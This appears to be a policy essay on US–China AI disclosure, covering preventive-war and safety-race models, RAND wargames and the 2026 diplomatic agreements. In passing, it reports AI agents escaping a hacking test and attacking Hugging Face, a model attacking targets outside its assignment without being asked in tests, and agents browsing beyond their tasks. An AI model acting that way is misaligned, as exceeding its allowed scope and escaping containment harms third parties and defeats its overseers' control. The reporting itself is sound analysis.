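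| Share of harmless programmes that disclose | Suspicion of a silent rival (10% at first) | Overall chance of attack | Suspicion of a silent rival (30% at first) | Overall chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| 50% | 18% | 0% | 46% | 65% |
| 60% | 22% | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| 90% | 53% | 19% | 81% | 37% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 100% | 30% |

If a rival initially sees a 10% chance that a programme is dangerous, disclosure by only some programmes is riskier than either secrecy or complete openness. Once about 56% of harmless programmes disclose, silence raises suspicion past the threshold for attack, and the chance of attack jumps from zero to about 50%. Most of the programmes attacked would be harmless. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors, which American officials took as proof of hidden weapons, resembles this case.

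A voluntary scheme should begin with facts that nearly every harmless programme would be willing to disclose, such as chip counts. If it began with detailed test results, many companies would refuse for commercial reasons, and a rival couldn't tell them from companies that refused because they were hiding something dangerous.

### Why some wars happen between well-informed states

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10. Each then expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave each between 40 and 60. Fearon's two main explanations for why they might still fight are private information and commitment problems.

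Private information causes war when one state is stronger than the other thinks. If one state secretly has a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 70%, it expects 60 from war and will reject an offer of 45 that its opponent considers fair. It could say it has the weapon, but a state without one would make the same claim to get a better offer. Verified disclosure can prevent this kind of war by making the claim believable, provided it doesn't also show the opponent how to counter the weapon.

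A commitment problem can cause war even when both states know everything. Suppose two states are competing over something worth 100, and one state's chance of winning a war will rise from 50% to 80% when its AI matures. The declining state expects 40 from war today but only 10 from war later, so its rival will later need to offer it no more than 10. If the declining state gives 10% of the weight to the present and 90% to the future, waiting is worth at most 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, even if its rival lets it have the entire 100 now. Since 19 is less than 40, it attacks. The rival would promise to stay generous, but nobody could enforce the promise once it was strong.

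A verified report that AI will raise the rival's chance of winning to 55% would reassure the declining state, which with these numbers will accept any rise up to about 57%. A verified report of 80% would lead it to start a war. But if it would lose 40 or more by fighting, it would wait however strong its rival was about to become. Whether AGI would let anyone escape nuclear retaliation, which Fearon doubts, therefore matters more here than the quality of the information, because losses from a nuclear exchange would be far greater than 40.

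Better information helps most with mistakes. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) describes confidence-building measures as ways to reduce opacity and the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. But the danger that disclosure is meant to offset is partly a commitment problem, because a state may attack preventively when it expects to be weaker later. Better information helps less when a government correctly sees that it is about to lose its position.

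RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but both sabotage each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does, so learning what the other side is doing doesn't change either side's choice. RAND finds that adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition less stable. These results depend on the payoffs the author chose, which may not match those of two nuclear powers with large economies to lose.

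### Secret programmes and attacks without proof

The opening example fixed the suspicions at 10% and 30%, but a rival's behaviour depends on how it expects others to react. A rival that knows a government never attacks on a 10% suspicion can begin a secret bid for dominance, so the government should become more suspicious.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model how a state's ability to see a rival's military investments affects the risk of preventive war. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make, whereas earlier theories of preventive war mostly treated shifts in power as something that happens to states through economic growth. In their model, peace prevails when other states can see an investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters it. When a state can hide its investment, it may be tempted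 to present the new weapon as a fait accompli, and its adversaries may attack without conclusive evidence. They apply the argument to the 2003 US invasion of Iraq.

A simplified game shows how detection works. The government still loses 100 if the rival achieves dominance and 20 if it attacks. The rival gains 100 from dominance, but loses 50 if it is attacked and 10 by making a secret bid. The government always attacks if it detects a bid, and must decide what to do if it finds nothing. If the rival always made a bid, the government would always attack and the bid would be wasted, but if the government never attacked because the rival never made a bid, a bid would pay. So each side does best by being somewhat unpredictable.

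| Chance that the government detects a secret bid | How often the rival makes one | How often the government attacks after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 90% |
| 30% | 26% | 82% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% |
| Above 60% | Never | Never |

These attack rates are very high because the example assumes that attacking does the government little harm, but the pattern is more important than the numbers. Moderately better detection makes the government attack harmless rivals less often, and the rival responds by taking a few more risks. Once the chance of detection exceeds 60%, secret bids are no longer worthwhile, and both the bids and the attacks stop. This result is the best formal support for pairing strong security with disclosure. Suppose spies gave the government a 65% chance of detection and better laboratory security cut it to 30%. Attacks on harmless rivals, previously absent, would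 become very frequent, and disclosure that restored the 65% chance would stop them again.

It also answers part of the objection that disclosure provokes a government with little suspicion of its rival. That government was calm only because it hadn't yet thought about how the rival would exploit its calm.

But the argument works only if the rival chooses whether to make the bid and believes the threat of attack. AI companies improve their models for commercial reasons, and their government may be unable or unwilling to stop them. The shift in power is then more like economic growth, and disclosing it raises Fearon's commitment problem again. The threat of attack may also not be believable, which is Mazarr's objection to MAIM.

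A rival's reaction also depends on what a state discloses. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe found in a 2016 model that a strong state's estimate of how long a weaker one needs to finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the fact that the weaker state is arming. So a declaration that a large AI programme exists would probably alarm a rival less than evidence that the programme was six months from a breakthrough. The same declaration could reassure the rival if it came with evidence that the breakthrough was ten years away.

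### Races in which knowing the score costs safety

Information can also make a race more dangerous even if no one attacks, by raising the risk of an accident that harms everyone, such as losing control of an AI system. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build a powerful technology in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They found that when the competitors are strongly hostile, such an accident is more likely if they know each other's progress than if each knows only its own.

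Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model. It works like this:

1. Two states each have a research capability, drawn at random from a known range.
2. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Every unit of safety takes a unit off its performance in the race.
3. The state with the better performance is more likely to win. A *decisiveness* parameter, *m*, sets how much better its chances are.
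4. The winner uses the technology. It succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that affects both states.
5. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If the other side wins safely, a state gets 1 minus its *enmity*, so a state with an enmity of 0.9 gets only 0.1.

If *m* is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance of winning, so the outcome is almost entirely luck. The chance rises to 65% when *m* is 6 and to over 99% when *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the state with the better performance always wins, which corresponds to an infinitely large *m*.

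In that extreme case, a leader that knows its rival's capability chooses a safety level equal to the gap between them divided by the enmity, up to 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is one-third, so it accepts a two-thirds chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.9, it can be completely safe and still win. If the two states' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the average chance of disaster is about 27% when each knows the other's capability and 13% when each knows only its own. The average is lower in the second case because a strong state that doesn't know its rival's capability assumes it is probably ahead and can be careful, whereas two strong states that know they are nearly level both cut corners.

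Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result reverses when luck matters more. Small differences then affect the leader's chances less, so it gains less from dropping safety, even against a close rival. States that know each other's capabilities also compete less when they see that the gap is large. In one worked case, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge as long as *m* is below 6. The researchers also find that the race is always at least as safe when states don't know their own capabilities, though that could hardly happen in practice.

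Ignorance can cause a race, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union. Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. A verified count of Soviet missiles would probably have slowed the American build-up, at least at first. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing to help develop the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

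The space race is an example of the opposite. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States discovered how close the competition was. It launched its own first satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues present all these cases as fitting their model, but a few examples can't test it, and there are other explanations. South Africa, for instance, had no neighbour capable of racing it. The wider evidence they review on arms races and war is mixed. One study found that most arms races raised the probability of conflict, but those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals did not.

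The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues leaves out attacks, so it can't settle whether disclosure prevents them. But it shows that the same disclosure could reduce the risk of war and increase the risk of an accident. If Chinese leaders learned that their best laboratory was only two months behind an American one, they might lose interest in sabotage and tell the laboratory to skip safety tests. The loser's carelessness matters more in AI than in a race that only the winner finishes, because the company in second place also trains and uses powerful models. In the model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows. When neither state knows its own capability, an enmity of 0.9 and equal shares of the risk would cut the chosen safety level by 45%.

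A report that a rival is two months behind encourages haste, but verified information about its safety work could offset this. A state that knows its rival still runs a full set of safety tests has one less reason to skip its own. Adding safety work to a disclosure scheme that covers test scores and chips would probably make it safer.

### What war games add

War games put people in the position that the models describe, though without the real stakes. RAND's 2025 *Cyber Surprise* exercises come closest to testing the danger of blindness. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account of RAND's report in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, describes six sessions in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in an emergency.

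At the start of the scenario, American intelligence discovered that China had an AI system, LING MAO, that could find and repair software weaknesses. As it came online, the United States began to lose its long-standing access to Chinese computer networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telephone companies, and Taiwan suffered serious disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence pointed to Beijing, but an AI beyond its operators' control or a third party could also have been responsible.

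Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use whatever access remained before it disappeared. Others suggested trying to steal the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. They had no reliable intelligence on what the Chinese system could do, and didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed. Disclosure by China wouldn't have told them about the American models, and a government that doesn't know what its own companies have built can't tell from a rival's test scores whether it is behind.

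The players' behaviour is consistent with blindness leading to attack, but the exercises can't show that blindness caused it. The scenario also included attacks on the American economy, which might have led even well-informed players to retaliate. To separate the causes, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, giving some groups a verified report on LING MAO and others nothing. If the report cut the share of groups choosing sabotage from 70% to 40%, they would need about 40 games with the report and 40 without it to detect the difference reliably. Six sessions can show which arguments experienced people find persuasive, but not how often a real government would act on them. The players were also advising an American president, so the results say little about how Chinese leaders would react to losing information about American laboratories.

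*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left to respond to AGI, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Disclosing information about how much time is left might therefore affect decisions more than disclosing a chip count. It would have less effect on disagreements over what counts as AGI, because two officials could read the same test results and still disagree.

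RAND has also developed Breakwater, a game specifically about preventive attack. RAND uses it to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect their tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which RAND published in April 2026, describes its contents as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. These can suggest ideas to test, such as whether players who expect AGI within a year attack more often than players who expect it in ten years, but they can't establish the probability of a real attack.

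People also discuss attacks outside war games, and that discussion can change what a government is willing to disclose. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* accused the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of suggesting pre-emptive strikes in a September 2026 report on stopping China from reaching AGI first. The newspaper has an interest in making American proposals look as bad as possible, and its article says the report's lead author acknowledged the danger of escalation. But a Chinese official who read the article would have reason to wonder whether evidence of rapid progress would reassure Washington or give it a motive to strike. The strikes on Iran's declared nuclear sites would add to that concern.

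### Gradual progress and sudden jumps

How long disclosure stays useful depends on how quickly AI changes. Mazarr gives several reasons to expect gradual change, besides the thousand small steps already described. Scientific discoveries still need validation and new goods need factories, so many advantages would take years to become tangible. He also thinks researchers will need new training methods and more varied kinds of computing, which would make progress more uneven across fields. He expects leaders on all sides to see this clearly enough to calm any temptation to use force.

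That last step depends on what leaders can see. If strong security hid the work inside American laboratories, Chinese leaders might not know that progress there was gradual. They could infer it from released products and the wider economy, but a company might keep its best models for its own research. Disclosure therefore helps convince a rival that progress is gradual, and gradual progress also makes disclosure easier and more reliable.

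A fairly old report can still be useful if growth is steady. Earlier estimates put the growth of effective compute at about fifteenfold a year, so someone reading a year-old declaration could multiply by 15 to get roughly the current level. With a quarterly report, the correction would be only about twofold. But the reader can't correct for a sudden jump without knowing that it has happened.

Suppose a trustworthy declaration shows a government that its rival isn't close to dominance. If the government expects some chance each month of an unseen leap that would bring the rival close, the government's suspicion rises from zero until the next declaration.

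| Chance of an unseen leap each month | Suspicion after 3 months | Suspicion after 12 months | Time until suspicion passes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 22 months |
| 2% | 6% | 22% | 11 months |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | Just over 4 months |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | About 2 months |

An annual declaration would be enough for a government that expected a 1% chance each month, but it would be useless for most of the year to one that expected 10%. This depends on the government's own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. It also depends on how much harm the government expects from domination. If it put that harm at 1,000 instead of 100, it would attack at a suspicion above 2%, and at 1% a month a clean declaration would calm it for only about two months.

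*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the transition to superintelligence took months to years. An unexpected jump, for example from a large algorithmic breakthrough, might catch China unawares, though IAPS would find such a jump surprising because progress has been fairly steady so far. IAPS also doubts that superintelligence could easily overcome nuclear deterrence, since states can keep their command systems off outside networks. Extra time gives the rival more opportunity to prepare an attack as well as to negotiate, so early notice won't necessarily calm it.

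A sudden jump is also dangerous because of what each side thinks the other expects. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which a government thinks its rival will attack if the rival believes the government is near superintelligence, and so concludes that it should attack first. Even a programme far from a breakthrough could be at risk if its owner feared being misread. Verified disclosure could stop the spiral at the start by showing each side that the other isn't close. Late in a race, when one side is close, the same disclosure would confirm the fear.

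RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that verification also becomes less effective over time in its model of mutual restraint. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, until AGI arrives, it repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but deterring a state that wants to be first requires a good chance of catching it and enough time afterwards to punish it.

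Suppose that cheating gains a state 10, keeping the agreement is worth 5 a year, and the other side would detect cheating 60% of the time and end the agreement. A cheater then expects to lose 3 for each year left before AGI, so detection deters cheating only if both states expect AGI to be more than about 3.3 years away. If they expect it in two years, the loss from even certain detection would only equal the gain. RAND suggests preparing arrangements that tie what a state gets after AGI to how it behaved before, since those rewards or penalties would still apply once AGI arrived. A promised share of the benefits could work this way, but only if the winner kept its promise, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

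A rapid jump would also resemble the most decisive races in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who link decisiveness to how quickly and certainly states expect research to advance. Under those conditions, telling rivals how close they are tends to increase recklessness. So disclosure would stay accurate for longer, leave more time to punish cheating and be less likely to cause a reckless race if Mazarr is right than if he is wrong.

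Mazarr's view seems the better guide to military and economic power, because armies and factories take time to absorb new technology, but it is less useful for predicting how frightened officials will behave. The players in *Cyber Surprise* reacted to a single system that improved one field, computer security, and several still thought they had to act immediately. A government can fear that it will quickly lose an important advantage in one field even if it doesn't expect instant superintelligence.

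Reports triggered by events would suit uneven progress better than reports on fixed dates. Rules could require a company to notify its government, and the government to notify its rival, within days of a model passing an agreed level on a dangerous task. But a government would have the strongest reason to withhold the notice when the result was most alarming. A rival that expected this could read a quiet period as concealment. Regular confirmations that no model had passed the level would make silence easier to interpret, provided that outside evaluators could check them.

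### Making an attack less worthwhile

A state can also reduce the danger by making an attack less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, to avoid disaster however the race turns out without limiting the pace of AI development. Like Mazarr's strategy, this would make an attack look pointless, but the defences would also reduce what a state could lose if its rival got ahead.

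In the opening example, an attack always worked. If it worked only half the time, a government would attack only if it thought the chance that its rival was near dominance was above 40%. Without disclosure, neither the government that suspected 30% nor the one that suspected 10% would attack. Full disclosure would raise the chance of attack from zero to 30% for the first and 10% for the second, because each would still attack if it became certain that its rival was near dominance. If an attack had no more than a one-in-five chance of working, it would never be worthwhile, so disclosure couldn't provoke one.

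So when a state is only partly resilient, full disclosure could be more dangerous than secrecy, at least if a rival doesn't use the secrecy to make its own bid for dominance. The state could share chip counts and broad safety practices early, because they are unlikely to prove by themselves that its programme is close to dominance. It would be wiser to wait until it has backup data centres and a protected power supply before sharing test results from its strongest unreleased models.

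## What the United States and China disclose to each other now

Neither the United States nor China has publicly agreed to give the other even its chip counts or information about its broad safety practices, which would be the least risky things to share first. By the end of November 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to open a channel for reporting incidents and, apparently without writing it down, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these agreements provides for declarations of training compute, inspections, notice of large training runs or test results that the other side can check. Apart from what it learns by spying, each government gets most of its information about the other's AI from companies, researchers and third countries, which publish for their own reasons.

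### From Geneva to New York

The two countries held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, with modest results. The most significant result, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), came six months later, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes some of the trouble in Geneva to who attended. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

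Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026. China announced the result first. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported at the time that Guo Jiakun, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, had said the leaders agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, and that the White House had made no formal announcement. Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed the agreement only informally.

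The United States and China took four months to arrange a meeting. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on 4 September that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, but they also discussed trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the economic talks in some detail and mentions the AI dialogues in one sentence. The content of those dialogues isn't public, but they seem to have produced the incident channel, because *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on it that weekend.

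### The September agreement in two versions

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares the two accounts' wording on AI, with the American text as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

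| Point | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
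| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The differences between the two texts are small. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Both texts mention a "next exchange", which suggests that both governments count the New York talks as the first.

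The exchange of views described in both texts doesn't oblige either government to disclose any facts about its AI. The incident channel could lead to more disclosure, since an alert would tell the other side about a particular event, but neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

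According to the Chinese list, the two countries' armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum isn't about AI, but it could become important if one side mistook an AI system's actions for a military attack.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York, that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology, and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He said one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between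 our two systems".

This is the closest either government has come to promising the kind of disclosure that might replace spying, but it covers testing practices, not test results. An American account of how to test a model for hacking ability wouldn't tell Beijing whether the newest American model has that ability. Because testing techniques can also improve a model, a detailed exchange of practices could help each side build more capable models while giving it very little warning of what the other's models can do. Officials can avoid this by keeping the discussion general, but that would make it less useful to both sides.

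Bessent didn't say in his prepared remarks whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Neither the Chinese account nor reports of Bessent's comments afterwards mention a session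 of the AI dialogue, so it's unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Officials may regard the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, but it produced no published definition of an incident or list of testing practices.

The main news on AI came on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Software that chose the target of a single drone strike and launched it would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

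According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The understanding covers more than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but it would be very hard to verify. A satellite can't see whether an officer approved a strike, and even a government that honestly followed the rule could have officers approve the machine's recommendations within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the two countries clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands.

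### What a rival can read without asking

American companies publish a good deal of what a worried government would want to know. With each major model they release a *system card*, a report on its tests and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

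OpenAI also publicly warned about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of its own scale for dangerous hacking ability. It confirmed this on 1 September, in a post called *Path to Astra*, and began giving customers access two days later. Chinese officials therefore had almost four weeks' notice of an unusually capable hacking model without a treaty or spying. The notice was voluntary, and OpenAI decided what to include.

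On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported its tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In simulated networks, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An allied government's findings probably carry more weight in Beijing than a company's own, but Chinese officials still can't repeat the tests.

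American companies have also disclosed accidents. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI published a report on 26 August, as did two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A foreign reader would learn a lot from these reports about how the agents behave and how their containment failed.

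The same incident shows a weakness in the planned channel. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Washington would have had nothing to report during that week, and Beijing might have suspected a deliberate attack. The Straits Times reported before the Shenzhen talks that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had called a hotline a step in the right direction but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The victim should be able to use the channel to ask whose system it is, since the owner may not know that it has anything to announce.

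Large data centres are hard to keep secret. Epoch AI, which estimates their power use from satellite pictures and public records, put the largest one operating in September, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, that could power roughly 950,000 of them. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the site's computing capacity is probably higher.

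More information may come from *embedded evaluators*, outside testers who work within an AI company. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. They could see unreleased models and internal practices that a system card leaves out. Whether this would reassure Beijing depends on what they're allowed to publish, and on whether Chinese officials trust evaluators who need an American company's permission to work there.

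Outsiders learn less about Chinese companies, except through the open models that anyone can download and test. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP (*Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026) that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October a security team with roots in California said it had detected a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division then acknowledged some "unintended web-browsing behavior", which it said came from evaluations of other companies' models, and denied any deliberate targeting.

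China publishes its AI rules. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI also published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The rules and the framework show what Chinese officials and researchers worry about, but not how any unreleased model performed.

| What a rival wants to know | Official exchange | What China can read about American AI | What the United States can read about Chinese AI |
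|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of released models | None | System cards, British tests, direct use | Open weights, which American testers can run and retrain |
| Ability of unreleased models | None | Occasional company notices, such as OpenAI's on Astra | Very little |
| Chips and data centres | None | Satellite estimates, company announcements, sales records | Satellite estimates, some sales records |
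| Dates of large training runs | None | Hints in company statements | Very little |
| Accidents | A channel that may not be working yet | Reports by companies and outside investigators | Mostly what outsiders detect |
| Leaders' intentions | Summits and the AI dialogue | Speeches, policies, press reports | Speeches, regulations, state media |

The public record therefore favours China on most rows, and Beijing has little reason to offer more as long as American companies keep publishing. That could change quickly if those companies kept their strongest models for internal use.

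### Chips, brakes and a president who won't "open it up"

The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump rejected the idea of sharing more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. This is the objection that the leading country has more to lose from disclosure, and Trump would have to approve any further sharing. He may have meant the technology itself rather than warnings about it, but his remarks didn't distinguish between the two.

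Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He had dismissed fears of AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both governments later softened their tone, and Trump told Fox News after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the APEC summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

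On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department also issued a rule that increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening chip controls while he led the talks on AI risk. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

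Export controls make declaring its chips much less attractive to China. A full list of Chinese-owned chips, with types and locations, would show American officials which of their controls had failed and which foreign data centres to cut off next. China would be helping the United States slow it down in return for reassurance it may not think it needs.

The controls may also reduce what Washington can find out without a declaration from China. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips still available under licence because China was building its own. Outsiders can estimate how many chips NVIDIA has sold and to whom, but they probably know less about the output and customers of Chinese factories. If China comes to rely on domestic chips, verified declarations would be more valuable to the United States but also harder to check.

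### What Chinese officials and scholars say they want

Chinese officials welcome the dialogue but describe it as one channel among several. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether it would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China may have more support at the UN than in bilateral talks, but the UN would be a poor place to exchange sensitive warnings.

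According to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, Xi said at the White House that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. Pairing disclosure with strong laboratory security would fall well short of what he asked for. His request is also consistent with China's desire for access to American chips.

Scholars quoted in the Chinese press expect the dialogue to depend on the wider relationship. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wants working teams to put the leaders' existing understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization says in the same article that the two sides must manage their differences over the chip rule and that Washington should take concrete steps to deal with the problems it has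 introduced. In a commentary on the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising.

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Chan thinks that Trump could approve the talks because he was confident of being ahead. These explanations can't both be right, though each could be sincere, and they show how much the two sides' estimates of the competition still differ. Commentators who think China is catching up may also see little need for American reassurance.

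### Modest proposals for the next step

In the Carnegie essay *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) doubts that binding agreements are possible and describes what the two countries could do without them, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce its own risks, and the two would use official talks and unofficial meetings of experts to share information about emerging threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities. He thinks some techniques are worth giving even to an adversary, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If a technical discussion became too risky, officials could discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

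Sheehan also argues that leaders who lack information about the other side's tests and guardrails will assume that it is racing recklessly. Trump's remarks seem to support this. According to AFP, he told CBS News in November that "China has no guardrails", although Sheehan describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. But those regulations are public, so if Trump meant what he said, published information had not been enough to correct him, and a dialogue would help only if its findings reached the people who make decisions.

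According to Sheehan, the Americans can't simply trust Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but a long technical conversation often shows whether those officials have thought hard about it. This is weak verification, because a government could send well-informed officials while its companies ignored their advice. It also depends on sending the right people, and Brookings warns that the mismatch in Geneva could happen again. Having trade officials lead both delegations, as in New York, could make that more likely.

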